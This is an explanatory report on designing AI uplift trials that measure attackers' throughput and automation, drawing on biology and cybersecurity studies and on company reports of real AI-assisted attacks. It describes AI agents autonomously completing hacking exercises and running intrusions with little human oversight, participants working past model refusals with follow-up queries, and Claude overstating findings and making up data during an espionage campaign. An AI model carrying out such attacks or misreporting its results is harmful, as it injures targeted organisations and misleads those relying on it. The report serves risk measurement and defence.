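# Designing AI uplift studies to measure throughput and automation as well as success on a single task

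## What is an uplift study, and why does it usually test one task?

An uplift study is a controlled trial that measures *uplift*, the change in what people can achieve when they have access to an AI system compared with when they use the tools they would otherwise have. Researchers have run such trials in education, medicine, law and software engineering, where AI might help people work better, and in biology and cybersecurity, where it might help people do harm. AI developers and governments use the results to help decide whether a model is safe to release and what safeguards it needs.

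An uplift study tests people who are using an AI model. Cheaper tests of AI leave the user out. On a benchmark, for instance, a model answers a fixed set of questions by itself, so a high score is weak evidence of what a person could do with the model's help.

### The two-arm trial

In the basic form of the trial, researchers randomly assign each volunteer to one of two groups, or arms. Both arms do the same task, but only one can use AI. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated than people who do not. It spreads those differences across the arms, so if the arm with AI does better by more than luck would explain, the researchers can credit the AI.

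Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial of this kind with 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in four-hour sessions, without instruction, on five laboratory tasks that together model a workflow of concern to biosecurity experts. The 76 people in the control arm could search the web, read forums and watch videos, but the team blocked AI tools on their devices and on the network. The 77 people in the other arm could use the same resources and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

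Most uplift studies share this basic design. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a project led from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run such studies or were running them in mid-2025. Fifteen of the 16 studies they discussed were randomised trials with at least two arms, one with AI and one without. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000 people, with a median of 110. Seven of the studies looked in some way at worst-case misuse. Only one interviewee came from an AI company, so these findings lean towards academic and independent work.

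According to the interviews, a study's result also depends heavily on its two groups. Real attackers do not volunteer for experiments, so researchers recruit students or professionals, whose motives and constraints are different. Some studies give the control group a search engine, while others give it a human expert or rival software, and the same AI will look more or less useful depending on the comparison.

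Researchers then have to score the work. Hong and colleagues recorded completion of each task against a threshold they had set, completion of an intermediate milestone, and the time and number of attempts it took to succeed. The staff who judged the samples did not know which arm had produced them. Other studies used different measures. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured novices' accuracy on computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) gave one routine exercise with bacteria to employees who had never worked in a wet lab and recorded which segments they completed.

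The last step turns two scores into one number. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple ratio:

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without AI)

A value of 1 means AI made no difference, and a value of 5 means it multiplied performance by five. If nobody in the control arm succeeds but someone with AI does, the denominator is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning sign, because AI has enabled something that was not possible before.

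Hong and colleagues' main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79. With so few successes, the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

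### Estimands and construct validity

An uplift figure means little until the researchers say exactly which quantity it estimates. Statisticians call that quantity the *estimand*.

Suppose a city library wants to know whether AI would help its volunteers translate leaflets. It recruits 60 of them, gives 30 access to AI, and asks everyone to translate the same leaflet in one working day. A reviewer accepts translations from 18 people in the AI arm and 15 in the control arm. The estimand is the chance that a volunteer like these produces an acceptable translation of this leaflet within a day with AI, divided by the chance of doing so without AI. The estimate is 60% divided by 50%, or 1.2.

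Small changes in the estimand can change a study's conclusion, even on the same data. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 25 people dropped out or missed too many sessions. When they were counted as failures, 68.8% of the AI arm and 55.3% of the control arm succeeded at growing cells in culture, one of the five tasks, and the gap fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 who attended regularly, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the gap was significant. The first comparison includes everyone who was offered AI. Limiting it to regular attenders gives up some of the protection of random assignment, because attendance is partly a choice.

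*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures what researchers want it to measure. If the library wants to know how well volunteers translate, its 1.2 is a fair first answer, although a single leaflet is a small sample of translation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for such trials, warns against relying on a single task in this way and gives the example of a study that measures programming ability with one coding task.

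But suppose the library really wants to know how many acceptable leaflets it will have at the end of the day. A volunteer without AI finishes one leaflet a day, while a volunteer with AI might finish ten. If 60% of those ten are acceptable, each volunteer with AI produces six acceptable leaflets a day, compared with an average of half a leaflet without it, a ratio of 12. The draw was fair, and 1.2 is the correct estimate of what the trial was designed to estimate, but it is what the proposed standard calls "a credible answer to the wrong question", because the library wanted to know about daily output.

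### The case for a single task

Hong and colleagues set five tasks rather than one, but all the trials above use a short list of tasks, fixed in advance, and score each task once per person. Researchers have good reasons to keep the tasks this narrow.

Practitioners say they test one task to keep studies feasible. A person who wants to cause harm can choose among many routes, and one expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that studies have to constrain those routes artificially to study anything at all. Each additional route needs its own materials, its own scoring and enough participants for a usable estimate. Researchers also can't rerun a human trial at will, as they can a benchmark, because each new version needs a new group of people.

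The biology trial had little statistical power even without testing alternative routes. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks, so they planned for about 75 people per arm. The tasks proved much harder. At the control arm's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, even after eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The team would have learned even less about each route if it had split the same people among several.

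Testing one task also makes scoring easier. Under the proposed standard, researchers should name one primary outcome before the trial begins, so that they cannot later choose whichever result best supports their hypothesis. This is easy with a shared task because everyone faces the same threshold, and a judge can apply it without knowing who had AI. If participants could pick their own targets, it would be difficult to rank someone who completed three easy ones against someone who completed one hard one.

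Safety is another reason to test only one task. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to carry out a real attack to see whether AI helps, so Vaccaro and colleagues recommend proxy tasks, which are harmless exercises that require similar abilities. They concede that performance on a proxy does not always predict performance on the real task. Building one convincing proxy and checking that it is harmless is already hard, and a trial in which people worked through dozens of targets would need dozens of proxies.

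Some kinds of harm require only one success. If the danger is that a novice produces a pathogen, it makes sense to measure whether a novice can do it at all. More attempts don't help when each has no chance of success. A single-task trial measures this ability directly, and may well be the best design available for such dangers.

Even so, a narrow result does not support a broad conclusion. The expert who defended constrained routes added that finding no uplift on one of them does not rule out uplift on the others. Paskov and colleagues worry that readers in government will take one tested route to represent a much wider range of behaviour. A "null" result may also mean only that the trial was too small. The interval in the biology trial still allowed for AI more than doubling the success rate. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers who claim safety to show that any effect lies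 within limits set beforehand, instead of reporting that they found no significant difference.

### From one task to many operations

The practitioners warn about routes that a trial leaves out. Even if researchers tested every route, they could still miss a change in how often one person takes the same route.

Suppose the volunteer with AI in the library example hands the work to *agents*, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The volunteer starts five leaflets in the morning and five more after lunch. Each leaflet takes four hours, including 24 minutes that the volunteer spends checking and correcting it.

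| Term | Meaning | In the library |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person who directs the work, alone or with AI | The volunteer |
| Operation | One complete attempt against one target, from start to a defined end | One leaflet, from opening the file to handing in the translation |
| Campaign | A set of operations run for one purpose against several targets | The ten leaflets together |
| Throughput | The number of operations an operator completes in a fixed period | Ten a day |
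| Concurrency | The average number of operations or agents running at the same time for one operator | Five |
| Attention time | The time an operator actively spends on an operation | 24 minutes |
| Elapsed time | The clock time from the start of an operation to its end, whether or not the operator is working on it | Four hours |

The same definitions apply to misuse, where the operator is the person behind the attempt and a target might be a company or an individual.

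Without AI, one leaflet took the whole eight-hour day. Timing a single leaflet would show that AI doubled the speed, but throughput rose tenfold. The remaining factor of five came from working on several leaflets at once, which timing one leaflet at a time can't measure. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a RAND study by Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), recorded speed. Trials that do this get closer to measuring throughput than trials that record only success, but they still stop the clock when the set task is done.

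A trial that gives each person one task at a time fixes the number of operations in both arms before anyone starts, so it cannot show that AI changes that number, however large the sample.

The biology trial also used a fixed list of tasks, though participants could try each one as often as they liked and work on several in parallel. Hong and colleagues counted attempts and found that people with AI succeeded at the cell culture task in fewer attempts and about six days sooner. But these were repeated tries at the same goal, so someone able to complete a task twenty times would have scored the same as someone who completed it once. Fewer attempts is a sign of skill in that setting, whereas an operator with many targets might use the time saved to start more attempts.

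Randomised trials can measure output against an operator's time if researchers choose that outcome. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts sort through emails that users have reported as suspicious. Analysts with the agent correctly identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77%. If Bono had measured only accuracy, the study would have missed most of the gain in output. Bono works for Microsoft, and the analysts were defenders doing a routine job, so the figures do not carry over to misuse, though the method might.

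Uplift can also be calculated for throughput. Vaccaro and colleagues include items processed per minute among the measures their ratio can use. Yet no published misuse trial appears to have used throughput per operator as its main outcome. The seriousness of that omission depends on whether AI lets one person run many more operations than before, whether those operations do more harm, and whether researchers can measure the change safely.

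## What have single-task trials found, and what happened when agents took the same tasks?

RAND has used the same set of hacking exercises twice, first with people who could consult chatbots and then with AI agents working almost alone. Almost none of the people completed the harder exercises, while the agents completed all of them. The two results, published four weeks apart, are a clear sign that a trial of people with chatbots can miss what AI makes possible. But several things changed between the studies, so it is hard to say what caused the difference.

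### People with chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned the first study to measure how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 157 participants had eight hours to work, half of them with access to AI. Some participants were novices, while others had technical skills, including a few with a background in cybersecurity. The models were among the best then available and included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants with access used them as chatbots, asking questions and carrying out the steps themselves.

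The exercises followed the format of *capture the flag* (CTF), a contest in which players prove they have broken into a practice system by retrieving a piece of text hidden inside it. They included three "attack chains", each covering a simulated attack from start to finish, so each chain is one operation as defined above.

AI made little measurable difference to whether people finished a chain. At every skill level, most estimates of uplift were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. On the harder chains, nearly everyone failed with or without AI, so those chains provide little evidence about uplift. When almost nobody in either arm can finish a task, scoring only completion doesn't distinguish a useless tool from one that gets people most of the way.

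AI had more room to help on the easiest chain, where access to it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that this may be "skill-levelling", a pattern in other studies where AI helps the least skilled people most. The evidence for it here is weak. If the 157 people had divided evenly into two arms and two skill levels, each group would have had about 39 people, and the margin of error on the difference between two groups could reach plus or minus 22 points, more than the gain among novices.

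Interpreting a gain in percentage points also requires knowing the starting success rate. Rises from 5% to 23% and from 50% to 68% are both gains of 18 points, but the first multiplies the success rate by 4.6 and the second by 1.36.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. A pass-or-fail score for the whole chain would miss most of this early gain. The gain might still matter outside the trial. Persistence has little time to help in eight hours, but someone who gets past the first step may keep trying for weeks, and RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

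In the same trial, novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither result was statistically significant, and both exclude everyone who failed, which can bias the comparison because AI may change who finishes as well as how fast. Even if the figures are right, they put a fairly low limit on how much this kind of AI could raise throughput, because someone who has to read every answer and type every command is busy for the whole operation. Attention time and elapsed time are then almost the same, so a person who works 2.2 times faster can complete about 2.2 times as many operations in a day.

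Refusals slowed people down further. Half of the participants with AI had at least one query refused, and 40% of those, about one in five of everyone in the AI arm, needed three or more follow-ups. So RAND's trial measured what people could do with models whose safeguards were switched on, and its figure reflects both the models' capabilities and their refusals. In the laboratory trial described earlier, Hong and colleagues gave participants models without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The two trials therefore estimate different quantities, though both are reasonable to study.

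### Agents with hardly any people

RAND then tested AI agents on the same challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, with Claude Code, an Anthropic product that lets a model write programs and run commands on a computer by itself. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, and model use cost less than $20 for the whole set.

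The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and they intervened only to get around processes that had hung. They concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now complete challenges that both novices and fairly technical people had failed using the chatbots of August 2025. Installing it may still put off some non-technical users, though a chatbot can help them do it.

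| | RAND trial | RAND retest |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Leading models of 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| How people used them | As chatbots | As agents, with minimal oversight |
| Who took part | 157 novices and technical people | RAND researchers |
| Comparison group | People without AI | None |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Targets | Passive practice systems | The same systems |
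| Result | Almost no completions of the harder chains | Every challenge solved |

On the harder chains, scores rose from near the bottom of the scale in the trial to the very top in the retest. That is a large change, but its size is hard to measure because the scores don't show how close people came to succeeding or how much harder a challenge the agents could have managed. Sperisen and colleagues say that CTF exercises may be approaching saturation, the point at which a test is too easy to tell one model from another.

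They also saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. RAND treats this as a security finding because if an organisation only partly cleans up after an intrusion, another agent may be able to build on what the first one left behind. It is also a flaw in the retest as a measurement, since a run that starts from another agent's progress is not a complete operation and takes less time and money than it would have on a fresh system.

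The retest recorded elapsed time and money but not attention time, so "minimal" oversight might mean two minutes per challenge or twenty. If each agent takes an hour, one operator could in principle keep thirty going at two minutes each, but only three at twenty minutes each. Nobody at RAND tried to run many challenges at once, so the result shows that an operator can hand over a whole operation, but not how many operations one person could handle.

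### Newer models or a different way of working?

Between the trial and the retest, RAND changed both the models and the level of *delegation*, the share of an operation's steps and decisions that the operator leaves to an agent. People did the work themselves in the trial, and agents did nearly all of it in the retest. Nobody gave the challenges to people using the newer models as chatbots, or to agents running the older models, so the two studies cover only two of the four possible combinations. A factorial trial, which tests all four, would separate the effects of delegation and model.

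Without such a trial, there is evidence from elsewhere that each change matters.

AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 with Opus 4.6, one of the two models in RAND's retest. Every model worked as an agent with the same budget of 10 million *tokens*, the chunks of text that models read and write, so the improvement came from the models. GPT-4o is older than the models in RAND's trial, so AISI's comparison covers more progress than RAND's trial and retest do.

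AISI's estimate of how fast models' "time horizon" is growing also gives a rough idea of progress over the shorter period. The time horizon is the length of the cybersecurity tasks a model can complete by itself, judged by how long they take human experts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon at 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Opus 4.1, which was used in the trial, came out in August 2025, and Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. At that rate, the horizon would grow to about 2.4 times its length in six months. If a hard attack chain was just beyond the older models' reach, an improvement of that size might be enough for newer models to complete it without any change in how people used them.

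Newer models might have helped the chatbot users as well. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed participants' chatbot conversations from Hong and colleagues' trial. They found that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled poorly written prompts much less well.

Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* provides evidence on the other side. The security firm and its partner Wiz ran 2025 models as agents on ten challenges based on real vulnerabilities. Two of the three models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also used in RAND's trial. The agents had standard security testing tools and solved nine of the ten challenges, according to SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges*. This suggests that the models already had some of the ability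 in 2025 and that people using chatbots were not drawing it out. The result is only suggestive, because the challenges differed from RAND's and may have been easier. The agents also became less effective when Irregular gave them a broader, less directed task, which is closer to what a novice would do.

An agent might get more out of the same model partly because it uses far more computing. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the heaviest chatbot user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. AISI gave its agents at least 10 million for a single attempt, and found that raising the budget to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. The fields and tasks differ, but the gap is wide enough to matter. Delegating to an agent lets an operator use 100 million tokens in an afternoon, more than anyone could use while reading every reply, and it takes no extra technical skill.

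The two changes may also depend on each other, in which case no single figure can describe how much delegation adds. In an invented example, novices complete a hard challenge 2% of the time with an old chatbot, 10% with an old agent, 20% with a new chatbot and 95% with a new agent. Moving from chatbot to agent adds 8 percentage points with the old model and 75 with the new one, because delegation helps little until the model can be trusted with most of the work. A pattern like this seems likely to me for long tasks, since an agent that fails at one step in five will rarely get through ten steps alone, while a person working with it could correct each failure.

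The missing comparison group is a smaller problem than it looks, at least for the harder chains, because the trial had already shown that people without AI almost never complete them, and nothing suggests that this had changed by the spring of 2026. The larger gap is the lack of novices. All four of the retest's authors had worked on the original trial, so they knew the challenges and could presumably recognise a hung process. The retest is therefore fairly good evidence on whether the agent needed cybersecurity knowledge from its operator, but only a trial with novices can settle whether a typical novice would set the agent up, notice when it had stalled and know when it had finished.

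Skill at directing AI appears to make a difference. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports observations of participants at an in-person CTF contest. People who knew little about such contests but a lot about AI achieved competitive scores, while people with moderate contest experience and little AI experience solved few challenges. A trial of attackers would naturally sort participants by cybersecurity knowledge alone. If this finding holds more widely, that sorting may miss the skill that matters most once agents do the work.

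Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes NeuroGrid, a much larger 72-hour contest with 36 challenges, and an analysis of 958 human-only teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight. About 73% of the AI teams finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams, and the advantage was greatest among lower-ranked teams. That fits the larger gains for novices in RAND's trial. But the teams chose which group to compete in, so the comparison was not randomised.

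Passive targets limit both RAND studies. The practice systems did not notice intrusions, lock anyone out or change in response, but a real company might do all three. An agent whose activity is easy to detect could do very well on a passive system and be caught at once on a defended one. Sperisen and colleagues therefore call for tests with active defenders, but warn that these cost more to build and that the results will depend on how good the defenders are. They add that AI may also be helping defenders, which a test of attack alone does not measure.

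Later results have weakened one version of this objection. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had autonomously compromised a simulated company network that AISI had hardened against attack. Unlike the designer of a CTF exercise, AISI had not planted a route for them to find, so it is no longer plausible that agents succeed only where someone has left a solution. The result does not show how agents fare against people who are watching and responding.

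This pace makes it hard to keep trials current. By the time RAND published the first study in May 2026, the newest models in it were about nine months old, and the retest superseded its main finding within a month. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, similarly argues that long trials do not fit the schedule on which companies release models. It proposes running new trials about every six months to check what benchmarks seem to show. Repeating a trial would help with the age of the models, but not with the other problem if each new trial again gave people a chatbot and a single task.

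### What two biology trials scored

The same difference between helping a person and doing the work appears in a biology study that used only computer-based problems. Zhang and colleagues recruited two groups of novices. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, worked on longer coding and design problems, typically one each. The AI condition offered several leading models from early to mid-2025, and participants could compare answers across models.

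With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% after statistical adjustment, and they did better than experts without AI on three of the four tests where the researchers had expert scores. The headline figure, a 4.16-fold improvement, is an *odds ratio*, which compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) with and without AI. The ratio of the two accuracy rates, the previous section's measure of uplift, is closer to 3.4.

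Novices with AI often did worse than the AI alone. On a molecular biology test, models alone averaged 0.49 out of 1, while novices with AI averaged 0.25. On another set of biology questions, the scores were 0.61 and 0.42. Most of the models on both sides belonged to the same generation, so these results are some of the best evidence that how people use a model matters separately from how good the model is. Participants seem to have overruled good answers or failed to get them from the model. One exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, on which novices with AI scored 0.28 and the best model alone scored 0.21, so people sometimes added something of their own.

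If novices can get better results by being less involved, a misuse trial that requires participants to stay involved may underestimate what a determined operator could achieve by leaving the work to the model. However, answering test questions is very different from running an operation, and the models in this comparison did not have to plan or act over many hours.

Zhang and colleagues scored whether answers were right. They allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and their headline figure counts someone who found the answer in the first hour the same as someone who needed all 13. The researchers did collect participants' best guesses at regular intervals. Scores on most of the tests improved over time with AI and hardly moved without it. Records like these could show how long a person needs to reach a given standard, which is part of what is needed to measure output. The study also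 left out physical work, so it didn't test whether a novice who knows the right answer could carry it out at a bench.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, tested the bench work with only ten volunteers. Researchers randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five to use the internet alone. The exercise took three days, and anyone who failed could try once more. A specialist briefly helped volunteers who were stuck, so the results do not show what they would have managed without that help.

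With only ten volunteers, the result depends heavily on how success is measured. On the first attempt, three of the five volunteers with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. Over both attempts, four with AI and three without it did so. If success requires a final chemical test to confirm the intended product, the figures fall to three and two. The AI group's advantage is threefold on the first measure but 1.5-fold or less on the others, and none of these differences would be surprising if AI had no effect.

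The Los Alamos researchers concluded that a single yes-or-no result is the wrong thing to collect. They recommend dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt independently, so that someone who fails the first part still provides information about the second. At each segment, researchers would record the number and type of mistakes and whether the person finished in time. They would also watch how people used the AI. During early trials of the exercise, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button, a problem that a completion rate would not have revealed.

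They go further and argue that uplift studies should give up on statistical significance in favour of rich description. That seems too strong, because governments need to know how large an effect might be, and they can't estimate that from a detailed account of ten people. Researchers can measure more than the final result without abandoning statistics, as the larger laboratory trial shows.

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in completion, but when they divided four of their five tasks into 22 steps, the AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. Averaged over the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This effect is modest and uncertain, but the estimate is more informative than a comparison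 of four successes with five.

Examining the individual steps of a task can change the explanation for a failure. In one laboratory task, participants first had to choose the right components, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials had asked for the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that many people had requested several components and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right components and the right method in their final attempt. Their success rate was 41%, about twice what the original coding implied, which shifted much of the blame from participants' hands-on skill to the models' advice.

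Measurements like these would improve almost any uplift trial, including one about throughput, because they show how operators spend their time and which steps an agent could take over. But they only track progress through one operation, and the operators in reports of real misuse move on to the next target.

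## What does observed misuse show that these trials do not record?

Companies that investigate misuse of AI have described single operators who went after dozens of organisations within weeks, and agents that kept working while nobody was watching. A trial that sets each person one task cannot record either. The companies' reports include some of the missing information, such as how many targets an operator took on, how long the work took, which decisions people made themselves and how much they left to AI. But investigators write these reports to help defenders, and omit many of the quantities a trial would need.

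### Targets per operator

The most complete count comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated attacker) working alone tracked 42 targets, including political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and got inside at least 14. The campaign involved up to 42 operations in about a month, and at least a third of them succeeded.

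The hacktivist also stole other customers' access to AI and so paid nothing for it. A trial that capped participants' spending on tokens might therefore understate what such a person could do.

Other lone operators have reached similar numbers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes one cybercriminal whose extortion campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month. Between December 2025 and February 2026, another lone attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies, according to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*, which draws on research by the security firm Gambit. Gambit's claims have some support from Anthropic, which investigated them and banned the accounts involved, according to Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*.

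The largest count is harder to use because throughput per operator depends on a headcount, which investigators often cannot establish from outside. Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) describes a campaign that breached more than 600 firewalls in five weeks, or about 17 a day, but Amazon could not tell whether one person or a small group was responsible. If there were five attackers, each breached between three and four a day. Anthropic had the same difficulty with a Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted roughly 50 organisations. It identified several operators, two of them undergraduates, but gives no total.

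Investigators also count different things as targets. In another of Anthropic's 2026 cases, an attacker broke into one software provider and used that access to take data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. This report's definition counts that as one operation, but a count of victims would give about 200. A trial can define in advance where an operation starts and ends, while an investigator has to count whatever the evidence shows.

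One attacker in the same report targeted about thirty AI companies in about four days. The attacker found an approach that worked once, then repeated it with small adjustments for each company. The ultimate aim was to access an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt to do so failed. Still, targeting seven or eight companies a day depends on reusing earlier work. Trial participants who face a new task each time never reach the point where another attempt takes little effort. Reducing the effort per attempt can raise the number of attempts, even if the chance of success on each one stays the same.

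### What people still do

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the case with the best information on human involvement. In September 2025, the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, several of them at the same time. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets, and the AI then worked largely alone. The operators had to give approval before it moved from exploring a target to attacking it, before it used stolen credentials to go further, and before it took data.

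Anthropic gives timings for two stages of the attack. In one, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, the AI worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. These may be the best published figures on attention time in a real attack. RAND's retest with agents does not include attention time.

Together, the two stages took three to ten hours of AI work and seven to thirty minutes of human attention. If the shortest AI time goes with the shortest human time, and the longest with the longest, the AI worked for 20 to 26 minutes for every minute the operator spent. One person could then, in principle, supervise more than twenty such operations at once. If the times are paired the other way, the AI worked for anywhere from 6 to 86 minutes per operator minute.

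Even that wide range may not be reliable. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data, so the attackers had to check its claims, and the minutes may not include all of this checking. Anthropic also sees only what happens on its own models. It can tell when an operator approved a step, but presumably has to guess how long the person spent thinking about it.

The report's best-known figure is that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* describes scepticism about it among security experts. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the timings. Anthropic puts the human share at 10% to 20% of total effort, but in the two timed stages people supplied only about 4% or 5% of the combined hours. These shares could both be right if the 10% to 20% includes choosing targets and building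 the software that ran the attack. "Work" has no agreed unit, so a trial would get different answers depending on whether it counted steps, decisions or minutes.

The Mexican case shows why it matters whether automation is measured in commands or prompts. Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands, not far below the share in the espionage campaign. But Hackread also reports that the attacker wrote 1,088 prompts, which produced 5,317 commands over 34 sessions, or roughly one prompt for every five commands and 32 prompts a session. Some prompts may have started long runs, but on average the attacker was probably at the keyboard for much of the time, and so could have had little time for a second target despite handing over three quarters of the commands.

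Anthropic's descriptions of the August 2025 extortion campaign differ. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". By November, Anthropic was contrasting the campaign with the espionage case and saying that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in the extortion campaign. The two statements are compatible if the AI carried out the steps while a person directed them. Yet the August report also credits the AI with some of the decisions, such as which data to take and how much ransom to demand. A trial would therefore need to record separately who carried out the steps and who made the decisions.

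Google's reports from the autumn of 2026 describe attacks with less human involvement. In October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warned about intrusions that attackers had automated with *agentic frameworks*, software that coordinates AI agents through the stages of an attack. In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a case that its analysts believe is the first attack run by AI from start to finish. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that no human took part at any stage of the intrusion, though the tools' speed came at the expense of stealth.

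"Fully automated" describes the intrusion, not everything that led up to it. Someone built or obtained the system, and its settings file told the user where to enter the keys for AI services. The evidence pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets, but Otto doesn't give the number of victims or say how long the attacks took, so the case with the most delegation is one of the least useful for estimating throughput.

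Other operators left only part of the work unattended. The Chinese-speaking group ran thirteen agents on a schedule to collect material from websites without human involvement, but its members took a direct part in break-ins. In a scam that Anthropic uncovered in April 2026, an app studio used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people on dating apps. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, an average of 117 a minute. The studio still had to pay real people to appear on live video calls. In a trial, the steps an agent can't do may therefore limit throughput, however many conversations or attacks it can run at once.

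Across its 2026 cyber cases, Anthropic found that people stayed heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. It also warned against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

### How quickly an attack comes together

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Unit 42, the investigation team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes one ransomware attack in which a person set the objectives and made the important decisions while agents did the rest. The intrusion took less than 10 hours. Unit 42 estimates that several human teams would normally have needed about two weeks to have the same impact. That makes the attack about 34 times faster if every hour of the two weeks counts, or eight times faster if the teams worked ten eight-hour days. One attacker replacing several teams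 would save far more labour than time. Both ratios use Unit 42's estimate, not a measured comparison with human teams attacking the same network.

A trial might also measure how long it takes to get a whole campaign running. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google reported that a criminal planned, built and ran a large credential-theft campaign in under six hours. The attacker used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and agent instructions that CyberInsider calls "predefined". If writing those instructions beforehand took a week, the first campaign took just over a week, and only later ones could take under six hours. Researchers who gave participants ready-made instructions would be measuring a repeat campaign, and would need to say so.

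The table puts these quantities together. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Case | Operators | Targets | Elapsed time | Human role | AI's share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | 1 | At least 17 affected | About a month | — | — |
| Espionage, 2025 | — | About 30, a handful entered | 3–10 hours for two stages; campaign — | Chose targets, approved key steps | 80–90% of tactical work |
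| Mexican agencies, 2025–26 | 1 | 9 entered | Up to three months | Wrote 1,088 prompts | About 75% of remote commands |
| Firewalls, 2026 | 1 or a small group | More than 600 entered | Five weeks | — | — |
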